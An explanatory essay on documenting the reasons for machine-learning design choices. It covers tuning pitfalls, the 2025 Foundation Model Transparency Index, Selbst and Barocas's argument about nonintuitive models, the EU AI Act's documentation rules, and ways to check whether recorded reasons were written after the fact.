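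Readers may miss a mistaken conclusion if a paper doesn't say how its models were tuned. Arnold and colleagues trained several classifiers to find reports of electoral violence in tweets from Venezuela, and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed reports and false alarms. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.237 with default settings and 0.479 after tuning. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method, scored 0.308 after tuning. A researcher who had tuned only naive Bayes would have wrongly concluded that it was the better method.

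In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers often credit a new design with gains that came from tuning. For example, they cited a study by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who retuned several language models and found that a standard older design beat the newer ones that had supposedly improved on it.

Lipton and Steinhardt also complained that papers present speculation as explanation. They criticised the original paper on batch normalization for treating internal covariate shift as an established fact without defining it precisely enough to test. They preferred the paper on dropout, the random switching-off of units, because its comparison of dropout to sexual reproduction appeared in a section headed "Motivation", where readers could see that it was speculative. Lipton and Steinhardt argued from examples and didn't count how often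 papers present speculation as explanation. Still, anyone who collects reasons from papers has to check which ones the researchers tested.

Some guidelines now include explicit recommendations to give reasons. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) recommend that scientists who use machine learning to simulate physical systems such as glaciers document which model structures they considered and why they chose the final one, including how limited computing affected the choice. A separate recommendation covers how to select hyperparameters. Jakeman and colleagues offer these recommendations to start a discussion, and nobody is obliged to follow them.

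### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual survey of companies that develop foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 of the 23 companies its researchers contacted on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

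The average final score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were much more open about the rules for using their models than about how they built them. On average they earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies, but 31% for how they acquired training data, 26% for computing and 15% for properties of the data such as its size. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. About half disclosed the stages of training and each stage's objective. Only IBM released code that lets others train the model.

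The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then, partly because the test is harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, and 55 are new. The researchers also added four companies, all with below-average scores. Fewer companies now disclose their training stages and objectives, which is better evidence of a decline because the researchers changed that part of the test very little. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it had used for training, but it no longer does. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

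A company could get a perfect score without explaining why it chose its settings. Of the 34 indicators on building the model, two cover the purpose of a choice, one about artificially generated data and the other about data processing. None covers why the company picked a particular learning rate or number of layers.

IBM, a very open company, estimates in its answer on costs that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million. Hyperparameter searches accounted for $2 million of that, as much as the final pre-training run. This is good evidence that IBM chose many of its settings by searching, but an outsider can't tell from it which values the company tried or why.

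Companies that let anyone download a model's weights may still withhold other information about it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the training data details required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

### Why a description of the model may not be enough

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued that people need a record of developers' choices to judge whether a model is acceptable. They distinguished inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but can't make sense of. Explaining how a model works helps only with inscrutability.

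Suppose the lender's model lowers the score of anyone who applies after midnight, and the lender explains this accurately. A judge could justify a rule that counted debt against an applicant, because everyone knows that debt makes a loan harder to repay. The midnight rule has no such obvious justification. People who apply late might miss more payments, or the pattern might be a coincidence in the old loan data. The rule might also penalise nurses and cleaners for working late shifts. Knowing the exact size of the penalty doesn't show which of these is true.

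Selbst and Barocas concluded that to find out why a model has the rules it does, people have to look at how developers built it. For the midnight rule, a regulator would want to know which loans the lender trained the model on, what the lender counted as a failure to repay, and whether it had tried leaving out the time of application. If the lender had found that a model without the rule was just as accurate, it would struggle to defend keeping it.

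This is a good argument for recording choices that affect who gets a loan, such as the training data and the cutoff. It is a weaker argument for recording every setting, because a learning rate seldom raises a question of fairness by itself. A record also can't establish that people who apply after midnight miss more payments. The lender would have to test that on new loans, and the record can only show whether it did.

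### What the EU's AI Act requires

Selbst and Barocas found that existing laws, including the GDPR and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, dealt almost entirely with inscrutability. The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to include in their technical documentation "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Annex XI uses the same phrase for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Both groups must also state what they designed the system or model to optimise for.

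For the lender, this would presumably cover the decision to use a weighted sum and the approval cutoff of 0.5. It's less clear whether it covers the learning rate, because the Act doesn't define "key design choice".

Most people affected by a model will never see these reasons:

| Document | Must it give reasons for design choices? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (Annex IV) | Yes | National authorities on request, and outside assessors for some systems |
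| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model (Annex XI) | Yes | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Annex XII) | No | Those companies |
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | No | The public |

The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including this documentation, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. A private lender could introduce a model in November 2027 and never have to document its reasons, as long as it did not significantly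 change the design.

The amendments didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models. Providers have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Under the original Act, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now inspect companies and compel them to produce information, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements.

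Providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with their legal duties. The code's documentation form has a "decision rationale" field, where providers explain how and why they made the key design decisions in training. The recommended length is about 200 words, which is enough to explain a model's size and perhaps its main training stages. The logbook for OPT-175B is far longer, and it still does not explain the peak learning rate.

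### Secrecy and cost

Companies can object that a record of their choices would help competitors. A rival who knew which settings had worked could skip part of an expensive search, and IBM's $2 million gives some idea of what that might save. This is a serious objection to publishing the record, but a weaker one to the AI Act, because officials must keep the documentation confidential. Confidentiality also prevents independent researchers from checking the reasons, so everyone else has to rely on officials having the time and expertise to do it.

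Wan and colleagues accept that competition and copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing how they build models, but doubt that this explains most of the differences in disclosure between companies. IBM earned all 34 points in this part of the index, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. One company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses.

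Companies may also worry about what a candid record would reveal in court. Facebook's internal documents were informative because employees wrote down their doubts about the weight on emoji reactions. Staff who expect a regulator to read their notes may leave such doubts out, so a duty to keep records could make the records less candid.

The work involved is a further objection. Another company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. Recording the reason for a choice takes a minute or two at the time, but much longer if someone has to search through old messages two years later. Producing evidence is the expensive part, because the provider may have to train more models if officials expect proof that a setting was better than the alternatives.

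Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the recent amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend simplified documentation, previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Leading AI developers are too large to qualify for this.

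### Reasons written for the file

A duty to give reasons may also encourage developers to supply reasons they never had. *Learning by Design* shows how easily this can happen. To illustrate their eight questions, Simon Enni and Ira Assent wrote a justification for each main choice in a system modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. They justified its five convolutional layers by saying that shapes and textures depend on neighbouring pixels. They stress that they made up these reasons for the example, but an official who found them in a technical file would have no reason to doubt them.

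Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, who developed AlexNet, gave more practical reasons in their paper. The memory of their graphics chips and the time they were willing to spend on training limited the network's size, and removing any convolutional layer made it less accurate.

The AI Act does little to prevent invented reasons. The provider of a high-risk system must complete the documentation before putting it on the market, but that may be years after its engineers chose the settings. The Act allows fines for giving authorities misleading information, but an official would need other evidence of what happened to prove that a plausible reason is false.

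The date of a record is one kind of evidence. The date on a file proves little, because anyone can reset a computer's clock. An outside company's log of when it received the file is more reliable. A developer who wants to keep the file private can instead publish its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing a single word would change the hash, so the developer can later prove that this exact version existed when the hash was published. But a dishonest developer could publish the hashes of ten files that give different reasons, and later reveal only the most convenient one.

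The contents of a record can also show that someone wrote it after its stated date, as when a note dated March cites the result of an experiment that finished in April. Claims about a search should also match the computing bills. If a lender says it chose its learning rate by training 40 networks for five hours each on one chip, its bills should show at least 200 hours of chip time.

Wrong predictions are a good sign that a record is genuine, because someone who invents a reason afterwards already knows the experiment's result and has little motive to include a failed forecast. Developers can make this check easier by publishing their plans and expectations before they start, much as Marin does. Anyone can then compare those expectations with the results and see which experiments the developers never mentioned again.
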